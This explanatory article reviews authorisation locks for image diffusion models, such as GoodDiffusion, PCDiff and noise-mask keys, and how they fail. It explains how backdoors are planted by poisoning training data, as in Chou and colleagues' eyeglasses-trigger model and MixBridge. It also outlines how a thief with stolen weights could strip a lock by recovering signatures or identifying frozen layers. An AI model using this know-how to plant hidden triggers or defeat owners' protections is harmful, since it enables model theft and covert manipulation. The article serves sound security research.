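# Authorisation locks for generative image models: how they refuse users without a key, and how they fail

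## What problem does a lock inside an image model solve?

An authorisation lock makes a generative image model produce good pictures only when a request carries a secret signal. Other requests get a fixed warning image, a black square or a spoiled picture. The signal can be a faint pattern in an input photograph, a numerical key, a special word in the prompt, or a particular way of generating the random noise from which many image models start. Developers build the lock into the model itself, so anyone who copies the model also copies the lock.

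In a typical case, a company trains a model that restores blurry or damaged photographs and licenses it to a customer, who runs it on their own server. An intruder breaks into that server and copies the weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. *GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this scenario to motivate its own lock and explains why ordinary defences fail here. Passwords and limits on the application programming interface (API), the channel through which programs send requests to a service, protect the customer's server, but the thief no longer needs that server after copying the weights. Encryption protects the weights on disk, but the customer has to decrypt them to run the model. The paper therefore assumes that the thief has a working copy.

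The scenario is hypothetical, but leaks do happen. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, a survey (Shi, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), cites the company NovelAI, which built its image models by modifying the open model Stable Diffusion and later reported a breach involving its proprietary software and source code.

The owner could keep the model and run every request on its own machines, but in the design of Qin and colleagues, handing the model over saves the owner computation. The customer still depends on the owner for every picture, because a separate network on the owner's side computes a fresh signal from each input. On the researchers' hardware, one pass of that network over 16 pictures took 207 milliseconds, while a single step of the restoration models took 933 to 1,189 milliseconds, and a restoration takes many steps. The customer gains no privacy, since it still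 has to send its pictures out.

### Passive and active protection

Most protections for image models help only after a model has been stolen. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner embeds in a model or its outputs and can later read back. A fingerprint is a stable quirk in a model's behaviour that identifies it, often without any deliberate mark. Either can help an owner show in a dispute that a suspicious picture or service came from a stolen copy. But neither stops the copy from working, and the owner has to find the suspicious picture or service first, which may never happen if the thief only uses the model in-house.

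Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Turn Passive to Active*, call this passive verification. They contrast it with active authorisation control, such as a lock, which makes a model work properly for authorised users and badly, or not at all, for everybody else. Researchers had already tried the idea on classifiers, models that assign a label to an input. In one scheme that Xue and colleagues review, a classifier predicts poorly unless the input contains a specific token. In another, the owner embeds "passports" in the network, and performance collapses when a user presents a forged one.

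A lock on a classifier can refuse users without the key by returning wrong labels, which are worthless to them, but degrading an image generator's output is less effective because the picture may still be good enough to use. Qin and colleagues make this criticism of PCDiff, an earlier lock that lowers picture quality for users without the key, so their own lock returns a warning image instead.

The terminology is not settled. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) defines a key as a small set of parameter values that restores an otherwise unusable model to its original function. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) instead uses "model locking" to mean rebuilding an openly released language model so that it runs as before but is much harder to fine-tune (train further on new data). Anyone can still use such a model, so it has no lock in the sense of requiring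 an authorising signal.

Active protection remains a small part of the field. The table of representative methods in Shi and colleagues' survey lists three for model locking (ModelLock, FMLock and PCDiff), twelve for model watermarking, three for fingerprinting and three for tracing a picture to the model that made it. The table is only a selection, and it omits *GoodDiffusion*, from the same summer, but the survey's text also describes the locking family as "still relatively small" beside watermarking and attribution. The survey also finds no standard benchmarks, with the gap widest for protecting models as opposed to data, so most of what is known about a given lock comes from tests that its own designers chose.

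### How diffusion and bridge models make a picture

Nearly all of this work concerns diffusion models, the dominant kind of image generator. Their training begins with noising. A program takes a photograph x₀ and mixes in random noise ε, a little at first and then more, until nothing of the photograph remains. The picture at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.

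To generate an image, the program reverses this process. It draws a picture of pure random noise, called the starting noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats. Because the network was trained on many photographs at every noise level, each step moves the picture towards something that looks like a photograph. Early samplers could need thousands of these steps.

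Noising and denoising every pixel takes a lot of computation. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, does this on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and a second network, the decoder, turns the finished latent into pixels. In a text-to-image model, a text encoder also converts the prompt into numbers that steer the denoising. Each of these parts can hold a lock. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lock that responds to special words in the prompt, and sorts earlier locks by whether they act on the text conditioning, the starting noise or the decoder.

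A diffusion bridge model starts from a picture instead of noise. Its training data come in pairs: a source x₁, say a blurry photograph, and a target x₀, the sharp original. The stages in between are mixtures of the two with some noise on top:

xₜ = pₜ · x₁ + qₜ · x₀ + rₜ · ε

The weight pₜ is 1 at the source end and qₜ is 1 at the target end, with the other two weights 0 in each case, so noise appears only between them. The network learns the route from source to target, and in use it needs only the source. Qin and colleagues test bridge models on three tasks: enlarging pictures from 64 by 64 to 256 by 256 pixels, filling in a masked 20 to 30% of a picture (inpainting), and removing blur.

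Every request to a bridge model includes a picture, so the authorising signal can be a slight change to that picture's pixels. An ordinary text-to-image request contains only words, so the signal has to go into the prompt, the starting noise or a separate key.

### Backdoors and triggers

The usual technique for making a model respond to a hidden signal comes from research on attacks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) demonstrated one in a generator of celebrity faces. The model produced normal faces from ordinary starting noise. Adding a pattern of eyeglasses to the noise made it produce one particular picture of a cat, whatever the rest of the noise looked like.

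Chou and colleagues planted the backdoor by altering some of the training examples and leaving most unchanged. In the altered examples, they replaced the photograph with a picture of a cat and changed the noising so that the trigger, a pair of eyeglasses, stayed visible as the cat dissolved into noise. A network that learns to reverse this process will turn noise with eyeglasses back into the cat. They found that poisoning 5% of the training data was enough, and that a few rounds of fine-tuning could put the backdoor into a finished, clean model. To count as a success, the backdoored model had to produce pictures from ordinary noise as good as an untouched model's, and pictures from triggered noise that closely matched the cat.

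A lock can reverse the way a backdoor works. *GoodDiffusion* does this by producing the good picture when the trigger is present and the warning image when it is absent. Unlike an attacker's backdoor, the lock doesn't need to be stealthy, because the owner wants every unauthorised user to notice it. However, a thief can use the methods that defenders developed for finding and removing backdoors against the lock.

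### Who attacks, and whom the lock protects

A lock's value depends on what the attacker already has. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, among other things, and access matters most for locks.

Some attackers can only send queries to a service. In *Beyond Semantic Prompts* these are unregistered visitors, trial users and people whose subscriptions have lapsed. The provider checks the user's account and adds the special words to the prompt. A subscriber then gets a full picture, a trial user a blurred preview and a visitor a black image. The attacker's best option is to sharpen the preview with restoration software. A lock adds little security against these attackers, because the account check already determines what each user gets and the provider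 could simply withhold the picture. The lock is mostly a convenience, because one system delivers several grades of output and watermarks the full pictures. It also does not prevent a paying subscriber from collecting outputs and training an imitation on them, which is called model extraction.

In the licence case, the white-box thief has the weights and the architecture but not the authorising signal. Locks make the most sense against this attacker, since nothing else prevents the thief from having a working model. Qin and colleagues also assume that the thief cannot reach the owner's signature service and has too little computing power to try every possible signature. They justify the second assumption by arguing that a thief with ample resources would train a new model instead of stealing one. This argument is reasonable for small restoration models but weaker for large ones, where stealing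 may save a great deal even after the expense of breaking the lock.

A third danger comes from a key holder, a user entitled to the signal, who is dishonest or whose account someone else has taken over. Xue and colleagues describe collusion, in which authorised users obtain service for outsiders. Of the 17 active schemes in their review, nine separate authorised from unauthorised users but cannot tell authorised users apart, so an owner could not trace a leak to its source. In the licence case this danger is close to plain theft, because the intruder is on the machine that sends requests for signatures and might use the customer's credentials to request more.

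Everything above concerns protecting the model's owner, but a picture's owner also needs protection when someone else feeds the picture to a model, for instance to copy an artist's style or doctor a photograph. The survey by Shi and colleagues divides the field into "Model IP" and "Data IP" (intellectual property in models and in data). The model's owner decides how the model trains and can make refusal the default, whereas the picture's owner usually has no say in the model and can only alter the picture before publishing it. They can, for example, add a protective mark, a hidden change that makes a model refuse the picture or spoil the result.

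An attacker has to produce a signal to use a locked model, but has to remove one from a marked picture. Compression and resizing, which are common online, can therefore hurt the authorised user of a locked model and help an attacker who wants to remove a mark.

### Measuring a lock

A lock has to keep pictures good for authorised users and make them useless for others. Researchers measure picture quality with three general scores, and *GoodDiffusion* adds two rates for access.

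| Measure | What it compares | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of a reference set | Lower |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | A picture with its correct version, pixel by pixel, in decibels | Higher |
| SSIM (structural similarity index) | A picture with its correct version, by local brightness, contrast and structure | Higher, up to 1 |
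| Abuse rate | Unauthorised requests that still yield a good picture, as a share of all unauthorised requests | Lower |
| Error rate | Authorised requests that yield the warning image, as a share of all authorised requests | Lower |

The owner wants the first three scores to be bad for pictures that unauthorised users obtain. PSNR and SSIM also need a correct picture to compare against. Restoration has one, the undamaged original, but a text prompt has many acceptable pictures. With pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR equals −10 · log₁₀(MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error, so 20 decibels corresponds to an MSE of 0.01 and 30 decibels to 0.001.

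To calculate the two rates, Qin and colleagues count an unauthorised result as abuse when its squared error against the correct picture falls below a threshold, and an authorised result as an error when its squared error against the warning image does. They give no value for either threshold. A higher abuse threshold raises the abuse rate by counting poorer pictures as abuse, so a strict threshold makes the lock look more effective.

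Their results allow a rough estimate of the threshold. In one face-enlarging experiment, every picture from a model trained for a single step counted as good, with an average of 23.6 decibels and an FID of 97.8. A fully trained, unprotected model of the same type reaches an FID of about 22, so quite bad pictures can pass the threshold. In another experiment on the same task, no picture counted as good, and the average was 18.3 decibels. If both experiments used the same threshold, it lies between 18.3 and 23.6 decibels. The exact value hardly matters for plain requests without a signature, since the results score about 5.9 decibels against the correct picture, far below any plausible threshold.

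An attack can partly succeed even when almost none of its pictures count as abuse. In one attack on deblurring, only 0.04% of the thief's pictures counted, but on average they were far closer to the originals than the warning image is. They averaged 20.5 decibels, slightly more than the 19.5 decibels in an attack on inpainting against a different version of the lock, where 69% counted. Perhaps the inpainting results split into good pictures and warning images, which would lower their average, while nearly all the deblurring results fell just short of the threshold, or perhaps the thresholds differed between tasks.

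The error rate is also incomplete, because it counts only outright refusals and not smaller losses of quality. With one bridge model on the face-enlarging task, the error rate was zero even though the lock made authorised users' images worse, raising their FID from 13.4 to 28.6 and lowering their PSNR from 32.0 to 28.0 decibels.

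## How can a backdoor be turned into a lock?

The table compares a lock with the kind of backdoor that it reverses.

| Model | Request without the signal | Request with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored by an attacker | Correct picture | Picture chosen by the attacker |
| Locked by its owner | Warning image | Correct picture |

### From the attacker's objective to the owner's

The lock in *GoodDiffusion* reverses an attack that the same group had already built. *MixBridge* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in bridge models that enlarge photographs or fill in missing parts. Earlier attacks on diffusion models, which the benchmark *BackdoorDM* (2025) reviews, mostly put the trigger in the starting noise or targeted text-to-image models. Chou and colleagues, for instance, had to change the noising formula to plant their eyeglasses trigger.

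Bridge models make this easier because they learn to connect whatever sources and targets their training pairs contain. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small black patch in a corner, to the source picture and replaces the target with a malicious picture. Training then runs as usual.

Write L(a → b) for the average training error on pairs with source a and target b. If x₁ is a blurry photograph, x₀ its sharp original, k the trigger and b the attacker's picture, the attacker minimises

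L_attack = (1 − π) · L(x₁ → x₀) + π · L(x₁ + k → b)

The first term keeps ordinary requests working, and the second trains the model to respond to the trigger. The poison rate π sets the balance between them.

For the lock, Qin and colleagues keep the same two kinds of input but change the targets. Signed inputs, which carry the signature k, go with the true originals, and plain inputs go with a warning image w:

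L_lock = π · L(x₁ + k → x₀) + (1 − π) · L(x₁ → w)

At each training iteration, the program picks one of the two kinds at random. The researchers set π to 0.5, so about half of the training teaches the model to refuse. An owner can choose any value of π because they control all the training data, whereas an attacker who can tamper with only part of it is limited to a small π.

### Locked classifiers

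SecureNet (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reversal to a classifier, so that it labels images correctly only when the input includes a licence key. The owner can later replace the key, or give different users keys with different privileges.

In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a 3 by 3 pixel pattern as the key, which they intended to derive from the physical quirks of an authorised user's chip. They trained the classifier on images with the pattern and correct labels, and on plain images with random wrong labels. They could weight the loss to penalise errors on the plain images more heavily.

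Yang and colleagues tested the lock on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One locked network correctly labelled 94.13% of the signed test images but only 6.02% of the plain ones. An unprotected network scored 94.23%. They compare the result to an if-else statement, because the network does the task if the trigger is present and behaves unpredictably otherwise.

A score of 6% is worse than guessing, which would get 10% right with ten equal classes. The network can only score below chance if it still detects something about the correct class and avoids choosing that class. The researchers' plots of its internal features for plain images also show faint groupings by class. The lock therefore leaves some of the network's ability to classify plain images intact but keeps it from reaching the output, which matters when a thief has the weights and can inspect those features.

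The same lock worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy on signed images fell from 76.35% to 69.90%, and the network still labelled 13.74% of plain images correctly, far above the 1% that guessing would give.

*ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), another scheme from this line of work, locks models that classify images, detect objects or outline them. It uses a generative model only to apply the key. The survey by Shi and colleagues wrongly presents it as a lock on generators, in which good outputs require the right key or prompt and other users get "degraded generations".

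The owner of the private training data uses an image-editing diffusion model to apply a short text instruction, such as "with oil pastel", to 95% of the training pictures, which keep their correct labels. The other 5% stay unedited and get a wrong label, which for classifiers is an added extra class. After training on this mixture, the classifier works on pictures edited in the same way and fails on ordinary ones. An authorised user must therefore edit each picture before submitting it, which requires the instruction, the editing model and its settings.

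The lock cut average accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93.94% to 5.72% across five collections of pictures and four pretrained networks. Editing the pictures with the right instruction restored it to 92.28%. The lock was much weaker on chest X-rays, which Gao and colleagues scored on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect diagnosis gets 1. One network scored 0.840 without a lock, 0.827 with the lock opened and 0.702 with it closed, so it was still fairly informative to someone without the key.

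According to the survey, PCDiff, another of its three examples of locking, extended the idea to diffusion models. There is therefore less evidence on locked image generators than the survey's table suggests.

Gao and colleagues also tried ordinary backdoor triggers as keys, in tests on photographs of cat and dog breeds. A pattern blended into the whole picture worked well, and one network was only 5.42% accurate on pictures without it. Small patches did not work. With a patch of size 20 as the key, the same network still labelled 92.70% of pictures correctly without the patch, so it had not learned to depend on it.

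Yang and colleagues nevertheless locked a classifier with an even smaller pattern. Their training may have emphasised refusal more, since they could give plain images extra weight, whereas only 5% of the training images in Gao and colleagues' method were plain. The networks and data also differed, so the reason for the different results is unclear. *GoodDiffusion* also uses a small patch, but devotes half of its training to refusals.

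### How one network holds two routes

A classifier produces its output in one pass, but a bridge model generates an image over many steps and has to keep moving towards the correct output at each one. Qin and colleagues describe their locked model as two bridges in a single network, one from signed inputs to restored photographs and the other from plain inputs to the warning image.

The training error of I2SB, the bridge model that they used to test the static signature, shows how this can work. At step t the network receives the current picture xₜ and the step number, and outputs a prediction ε(xₜ, t). For a pair with target b, its error is

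‖ ε(xₜ, t) − (xₜ − b)/σₜ ‖²

where σₜ is a known noise level. The correct output is the difference between the current picture and the target, divided by that noise level. For a signed input the target is the true original x₀, and for a plain input it is the warning image w.

If the network cannot tell which kind of input it has, the output with the lowest expected squared error is an average. Suppose that, given xₜ, the probability that the request was signed is s. The best output then points towards

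s · (best estimate of x₀) + (1 − s) · w

When s is 0.5, the target is an even blend of the photograph and the warning. s is close to 1 when the input carries a readable signature and close to 0 when it has none, so each request gets a single clear target.

The signature matters most in the early steps. As generation proceeds, the source's weight pₜ in the bridge formula shrinks, so the signature fades, while the target's weight qₜ grows and more of the target appears. By the time the signature has faded, the picture already looks like either a photograph or the warning, which is enough to keep the network on the same route. The lock has no separate password check that a thief could delete, because the weights that restore the picture also determine the route.

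The group's earlier results suggested that one network would do this badly. *MixBridge* includes a proof that a single bridge network trained on several tasks tends towards a geometric average of their distributions:

p(xₜ | x₀) ∝ ∏ᵢ p(xₜ | x₀, i)^p(i | z)

Here i is either the clean task or one of the backdoor tasks, and z stands for the current picture and the two ends of the route. The exponent is the probability that the request belongs to task i.

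In the accompanying experiment, an I2SB model enlarged faces from 32 by 32 to 128 by 128 pixels. Its FID on clean inputs worsened from 72.6 without a backdoor to between 132.8 and 135.8 with one, and to 161.4 with three. To fix this, the researchers trained a separate network for each task and added a router, another network that sets how much each one contributes.

*GoodDiffusion* goes back to a single network and loses far less quality. The formula allows this because, when the signature makes the task obvious, one exponent is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the average reduces to the right task.

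But unreadable triggers probably do not explain the poor results in the earlier experiment. The reported 30 to 33% success rate with one planted backdoor is an average over three backdoors, two of which the model had not learned, so the planted one must have worked at least about 90% of the time. The network could usually recognise the trigger, yet its ordinary pictures still got worse.

The difficulty of the second task may matter more. Each backdoor in *MixBridge* had ten malicious pictures, and the network had to produce the one closest to the input. A lock needs only one warning image for every input, which leaves more of the network's capacity for restoration. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in picture size.

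### A fixed patch of noise

The simplest version of *GoodDiffusion* uses a static signature, the same for every picture. The owner draws a patch of random noise once and adds it to the same place in every authorised input:

signed input = x₁ + M ⊙ η

The mask M is 1 inside a small region and 0 elsewhere, η is Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve), and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In the experiments, the patch was in the bottom right corner.

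Qin and colleagues describe this signature as subtle, but their tests used noise with a standard deviation of 1. Diffusion models commonly scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, and on that scale the patch would be easy to see. A visible signature does not weaken the lock as long as outsiders do not have a copy.

They tested the static version with I2SB on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. The table compares this version with an unprotected I2SB model on the same tasks.

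| Task | FID, unprotected | FID, signed | FID, plain | PSNR, unprotected | PSNR, signed | PSNR, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging | 22.05 | 25.61 | 374.10 | 32.48 | 30.92 | 5.87 |
| Inpainting | 17.39 | 23.47 | 368.15 | 25.15 | 21.69 | 5.87 |
| Deblurring | 28.78 | 24.75 | 376.25 | 32.06 | 30.68 | 5.88 |

No plain request produced a good picture in any of the three tasks, so the abuse rate was zero. Plain requests also scored nearly the same across tasks, as expected if the model returned the same warning image every time.

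The lock makes the model somewhat less accurate for authorised users. PSNR fell by 1.4 to 1.6 decibels for deblurring and enlarging, which corresponds to roughly 40% more squared error. It fell by 3.5 decibels for inpainting, which more than doubles the squared error. FID got worse on two tasks but improved on deblurring, where the locked model's pictures looked more like real photographs as a group but matched their own originals less closely. Part of the loss may come from spending half of the training on refusals.

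The researchers report no error rate for the static version, but the PSNR figures limit how many signed requests it could have refused. A warning image scores about 5.9 decibels. If the reported figure is an average over pictures, and the accepted pictures were no better than the unprotected model's, then it refused at most about 6% of enlarging requests, 5% of deblurring requests and 18% of inpainting requests. The true rates are probably much lower, since the limits are reached only if refusals caused the whole loss of quality.

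These results come from one bridge model and one face dataset, and they cover only users who do not try to find the signature. Someone who has stolen the weights can recover a static signature by optimisation, so Qin and colleagues replaced it in their main design with a network that computes a new signature for each input.

### A secret phrase in the prompt

In a small trial on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Qin and colleagues adapted methods from EvilEdit, a backdoor attack on text-to-image models, so that the model made good pictures only when the prompt contained a special piece of text.

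The evaluation used FID, which compares the outputs with randomly chosen photographs from the MS-COCO collection, and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. A higher CLIP score is better.

| Model | Setting | FID | CLIP score | Error rate | Abuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unprotected | 50.99 | 31.22 | – | – |
| | With the secret text | 50.62 | 30.98 | 0.6% | – |
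| | Without it | 284.26 | 17.21 | – | 3.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Unprotected | 50.00 | 31.24 | – | – |
| | With the secret text | 50.70 | 31.07 | 0.7% | – |
| | Without it | 282.63 | 17.83 | – | 4.5% |

Authorised users lost almost nothing in these tests, less than with the bridge models. But the refusals were less reliable. About one in 30 unauthorised requests got through on version 1.4, and about one in 22 on version 1.5.

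Such rates matter more for text-to-image models, because a user can rerun a prompt with new starting noise. If the lock's failures depend on the noise, someone without the secret text would get a good picture after about 22 to 30 attempts on average, a small obstacle for a thief running the model on their own machine. If they depend on the prompt, certain prompts would always get through. The published rates do not distinguish between these cases.

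The meaning of the abuse rate is also unclear, because a prompt has no single correct picture to compare against and the researchers do not explain what test they used instead.

The secret text is another static signal. The same words unlock every request, so anyone who learns them can use a stolen copy of the model for any prompt.

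## What if the key is built into the network or the starting noise?

Some locks look for the authorising signal in the request, as a signed photograph or a secret prompt word. Others take the key separately, so the user types an ordinary prompt, or none at all, and supplies a string of bits that changes how the network processes the picture or how the program draws its random noise. Such a key can be hundreds or thousands of bits long, and designers often cite the number of possible keys as evidence of security, but that number matters only if a thief has no easier option than guessing the whole key.

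### A key module in the decoder

*PCDiff* (Gai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds a 128-bit key into Stable Diffusion 2.1 by changing only the decoder, leaving the text encoder and the denoising network unchanged.

A new component, the fuser layer, applies the key in two steps. An embedding module first turns the bits K into a list of numbers V. A dynamic convolution then combines V with the image features F, the intermediate numbers from which the decoder builds the picture. An ordinary convolution slides a small filter with fixed weights across the features, whereas here the key influences what the filter does. The layer adds the result to the features that it received:

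V = Embedding(K)

F′ = DynamicConv(F, V) + F

The final "+ F" is a residual connection, which lets the original features bypass the convolution. Gai and colleagues included it to preserve image information, but it also preserves that information for users with the wrong key.

They also inserted extra layers with the same structure as the decoder's own. Some are "mid blocks", which process the features before the decoder enlarges them. Others are upsampling layers, which do the enlarging, each paired with a downsampling layer that restores the size. During training, the original layers stayed frozen and only the new ones changed. The loss compares the locked model's picture y with the original model's picture y₀:

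L = MAE(y, y₀) + LPIPS(y, y₀)

MAE is the average absolute difference between pixels, and LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people.

PCDiff's loss rewards good pictures with the right key but has no term for wrong keys. *GoodDiffusion*, by contrast, devotes half of its training to refusals. PCDiff's key stays constant throughout training, so nothing in training makes the new layers depend on it. A wrong key spoils the picture only because it produces an embedding that was absent from training.

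Gai and colleagues tested three configurations. Configuration 86 has eight mid blocks and six upsampling layers in total, 204 has twenty and four, and 208 has twenty and eight. For each condition, they generated 500 pictures and scored them against the original model's output.

| Configuration | FID, right key | FID, random wrong key | FID, fuser removed | PSNR, right key | PSNR, random wrong key | PSNR, fuser removed |
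|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 8.5 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 28.0 | 24.6 | 22.2 |
| 204 | 8.5 | 34.8 | 39.4 | 30.1 | 25.3 | 21.5 |
| 208 | 11.3 | 44.3 | 63.8 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 17.3 |

In every configuration, PSNR was higher with the fuser and a random key than without the fuser. The random key gave a little under half of the improvement, in decibels, that the right key gave. Part of the fuser's benefit therefore doesn't depend on the key, as one would expect from how it was trained.

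### Do degraded pictures amount to refusal?

With the correct key, configuration 86 has a PSNR of 28.0 decibels, which means a typical pixel error of about 10 brightness levels out of 255. With a wrong key, the error rises to about 15, and SSIM falls only from 0.91 to 0.87. Gai and colleagues say the wrong-key pictures somewhat resemble the normal ones but have noticeable artefacts and colour distortions.

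GoodDiffusion's warning images scored about 5.9 decibels, and its threshold for abuse appeared to lie between 18.3 and 23.6. By that standard, an average wrong-key picture from PCDiff's configuration 86 or 204 would count as successful abuse. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but PCDiff's wrong-key results are much closer to a working model's output than to a refusal.

The scores also measure only how far a picture departs from the one the original model would have made, and a thief doesn't need that exact picture. A shift in colour lowers PSNR but may not matter for an advertisement or a background. A small artefact across a face can ruin a picture while barely changing its score. To find out whether the lock prevents unauthorised use, researchers would have to ask people whether they could use the pictures, and Gai and colleagues report no such test.

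Two attempts to repair the wrong-key pictures, as a thief might, failed to bring back the original quality. Real-ESRGAN, a public restoration model, changed little. In configuration 86, it improved the FID from 36.3 to 34.2 but lowered the PSNR from 24.6 to 24.4. The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2, prompted to enhance fine details while preserving the content, made both scores much worse, with an FID of 75.4 and a PSNR of 19.6.

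But these were general-purpose tools. Real-ESRGAN's training covered common kinds of damage such as blur and compression, not this decoder's particular errors. An inpainting model redraws parts of the picture, which lowers PSNR even when the result looks fine. An attacker could mount a stronger attack by training a small network on pairs of spoiled and clean pictures. Anyone could have made such pairs in this experiment, because the original model was public.

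### The price for key holders

The lock makes the model larger and slower. Gai and colleagues report 18% more parameters (1.54 billion instead of 1.30 billion) and 23 to 25% more peak memory. Average generation time per batch rose from 6.61 seconds to 7.30 in configuration 86 and to about 10.5 (59% longer) in the two larger ones. They list the same parameter count and file size for all three configurations, although configuration 208 adds many more layers than 86, so either the added layers share weights or some of the figures are wrong.

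Because the original layers stay frozen, the designers expected existing watermarks to keep working. They tested three on a smaller configuration, with four added mid blocks and one added upsampling layer, so the results do not cover the versions in the table above. Gaussian Shading, which hides its mark in the starting noise, was unaffected. Tree-Ring, which also marks the starting noise, became somewhat less reliable on cropped pictures but otherwise hardly changed. For Stable Signature, the share of watermark bits recovered correctly fell from 98% to 90% in untouched pictures, and from 89% to 63% in pictures with random parts removed. This is probably because Stable Signature puts its mark in the decoder, where the lock adds its layers. The claim that watermarks remain "fully effective" therefore holds much better for marks in the starting noise.

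In *LOCKEY*, a method from Sony AI, the model receives a user-specific key along with the ordinary input and degrades its output if the key is invalid. It also embeds the key in the picture as a watermark, so that the model's owner can tell which user made the picture.

*FMLock* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2024) is a related scheme for foundation models, large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe it in one sentence, as a mechanism that changes the model's behaviour depending on whether the correct key is present, and they report no results for it. Their table lists FMLock beside PCDiff, but this is weak evidence that anyone has tested FMLock on image generation, because the survey misdescribes ModelLock.

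### How long would it take to strip the lock out?

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to try. A thief with the weights might instead delete the added layers. Gai and colleagues argued that this would be extremely difficult because the added layers have the same structure as the original ones, so the thief couldn't easily tell them apart and would have to try different combinations.

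They count the combinations for a decoder that originally had two mid blocks and three upsampling operations. With m added mid blocks, the thief must pick the two originals out of m + 2. With n added upsampling layers, there are n + 1 candidates for each of the three operations. Their estimate of the cracking time is

T = t × [C(m + 2, 2) + (n + 1)³]

where t is the time for one test and C(m + 2, 2) is the number of ways to choose two items from m + 2. They conclude that the time "grows exponentially" with the number of added layers.

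The work grows polynomially, not exponentially. C(m + 2, 2) equals (m + 2)(m + 1)/2, which grows with the square of m, and the other term grows with the cube of n. Exponential growth would mean that each extra layer multiplied the work by some fixed factor, as each extra bit doubles the number of keys.

The formula is also doubtful because it adds the two counts. Adding is correct if the thief can confirm the right mid blocks before finding the right upsampling layers. If the picture becomes recognisably clean only when both choices are right, the thief has to try every pairing, so the counts should be multiplied. The table below gives both versions, using each configuration's average generation time per batch as the time for one test.

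| Configuration | Candidates, counts added | Time | Candidates, counts multiplied | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 244 | 30 minutes | 6,048 | 12 hours |
| 204 | 254 | 45 minutes | 12,160 | 36 hours |
| 208 | 702 | 2 hours | 97,280 | 12 days |

For example, in configuration 208, C(20, 2) is 190 and 8³ is 512. Their sum is 702 candidates, and their product is 97,280. At about 10.5 seconds per candidate, a thief could try all 97,280 in about twelve days on one graphics card, or in about a day on twelve.

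Even these times are probably too long. The lock affects only the decoder, so a thief can save one finished latent and decode it repeatedly instead of generating a new picture for every test. A decoder without the extra layers also runs faster than the locked one.

The owner could add more layers. Doubling the additions in configuration 208, to 36 mid blocks and 14 upsampling layers, would raise the larger count to about 2.4 million, which would take about nine months to work through on one card at the same speed. But it would also slow down every legitimate request, and the researchers found that picture quality declined as they added layers.

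In their experiments with configuration 86, deleting a few layers at random, or keeping a random selection of the original size, made the pictures much worse. This shows that a wrong selection fails, but not how quickly a thief would find the right one.

### What the frozen layers leave behind

The design gives a thief another advantage, although this is an inference that Gai and colleagues did not test. Training never changed the original layers, so a thief who deletes the fuser and all the added layers is left with the original decoder at full quality. The thief would then get better pictures than a paying customer, whose output with the right key differs slightly from the original model's.

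Finding those layers may require no search. The experiments used the public Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the underlying model, so anyone could download it and identify the added layers by comparing weights, because only the frozen layers would match the public copy exactly. The fuser is also easy to find because it is the part that takes the key as input.

The thief could even ignore the stolen decoder. PCDiff leaves the denoising network unlocked, so the network produces the same latent with or without a key, and any decoder built for that kind of latent can turn it into a picture. If a company spends heavily on training its own denoising network but keeps Stable Diffusion's standard decoder, the thief can get an unlocked copy of that decoder for free and use it with the stolen network.

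A private decoder would protect a company better, because the thief would have nothing to compare against and no ready replacement. The thief could still search through combinations, since the true layers are somewhere in the stolen file. A lock that withheld some of the true weights, like the weight keys in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, would not have this weakness.

### A secret pattern in the noise

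Tanaka and Nakamura (2025), in *Access Control for Diffusion Models by Random Masking the Covariance*, lock the denoising network. They want to stop people from making fake images with downloadable models, so their model is meant to run on the user's own machine but work only for approved users.

Diffusion models normally train on standard Gaussian noise, which has a variance of 1 at every pixel. A model works poorly if it generates images from a different kind of noise than it was trained on. Tanaka and Nakamura use this to lock a model by training it with a secret noise pattern.

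They divide the picture into square blocks of n by n pixels, separately for the red, green and blue channels. For each block they choose at random between a low variance, 1/σ², and a high one, σ². The list of choices is a mask m, which they draw once and then keep fixed. To produce the secret noise, the program draws ordinary Gaussian noise z and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the square root of the mask:

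ε = √m ⊙ z

With σ = 3, the noise is three times as strong as usual in some blocks and a third as strong in others. The network trains only on this noise. A key holder uses the mask to draw both the starting noise and the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each later step.

Each block contributes one bit to the key, so for a picture of height H and width W the key length is

N = 3 × (H/n) × (W/n)

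A picture of 64 by 64 pixels with blocks of 2 by 2 would have a key of 3,072 bits, and 2³⁰⁷² possible masks.

Tanaka and Nakamura trained a face generator on 16,000 CelebA photographs with n = 2 and σ = 3. They compared three kinds of user: one with the correct mask, one with a random wrong mask and the right value of σ, and one with ordinary Gaussian noise. They used FID to compare the results with the training photographs, and ran a face detector on 320 pictures from each kind of user.

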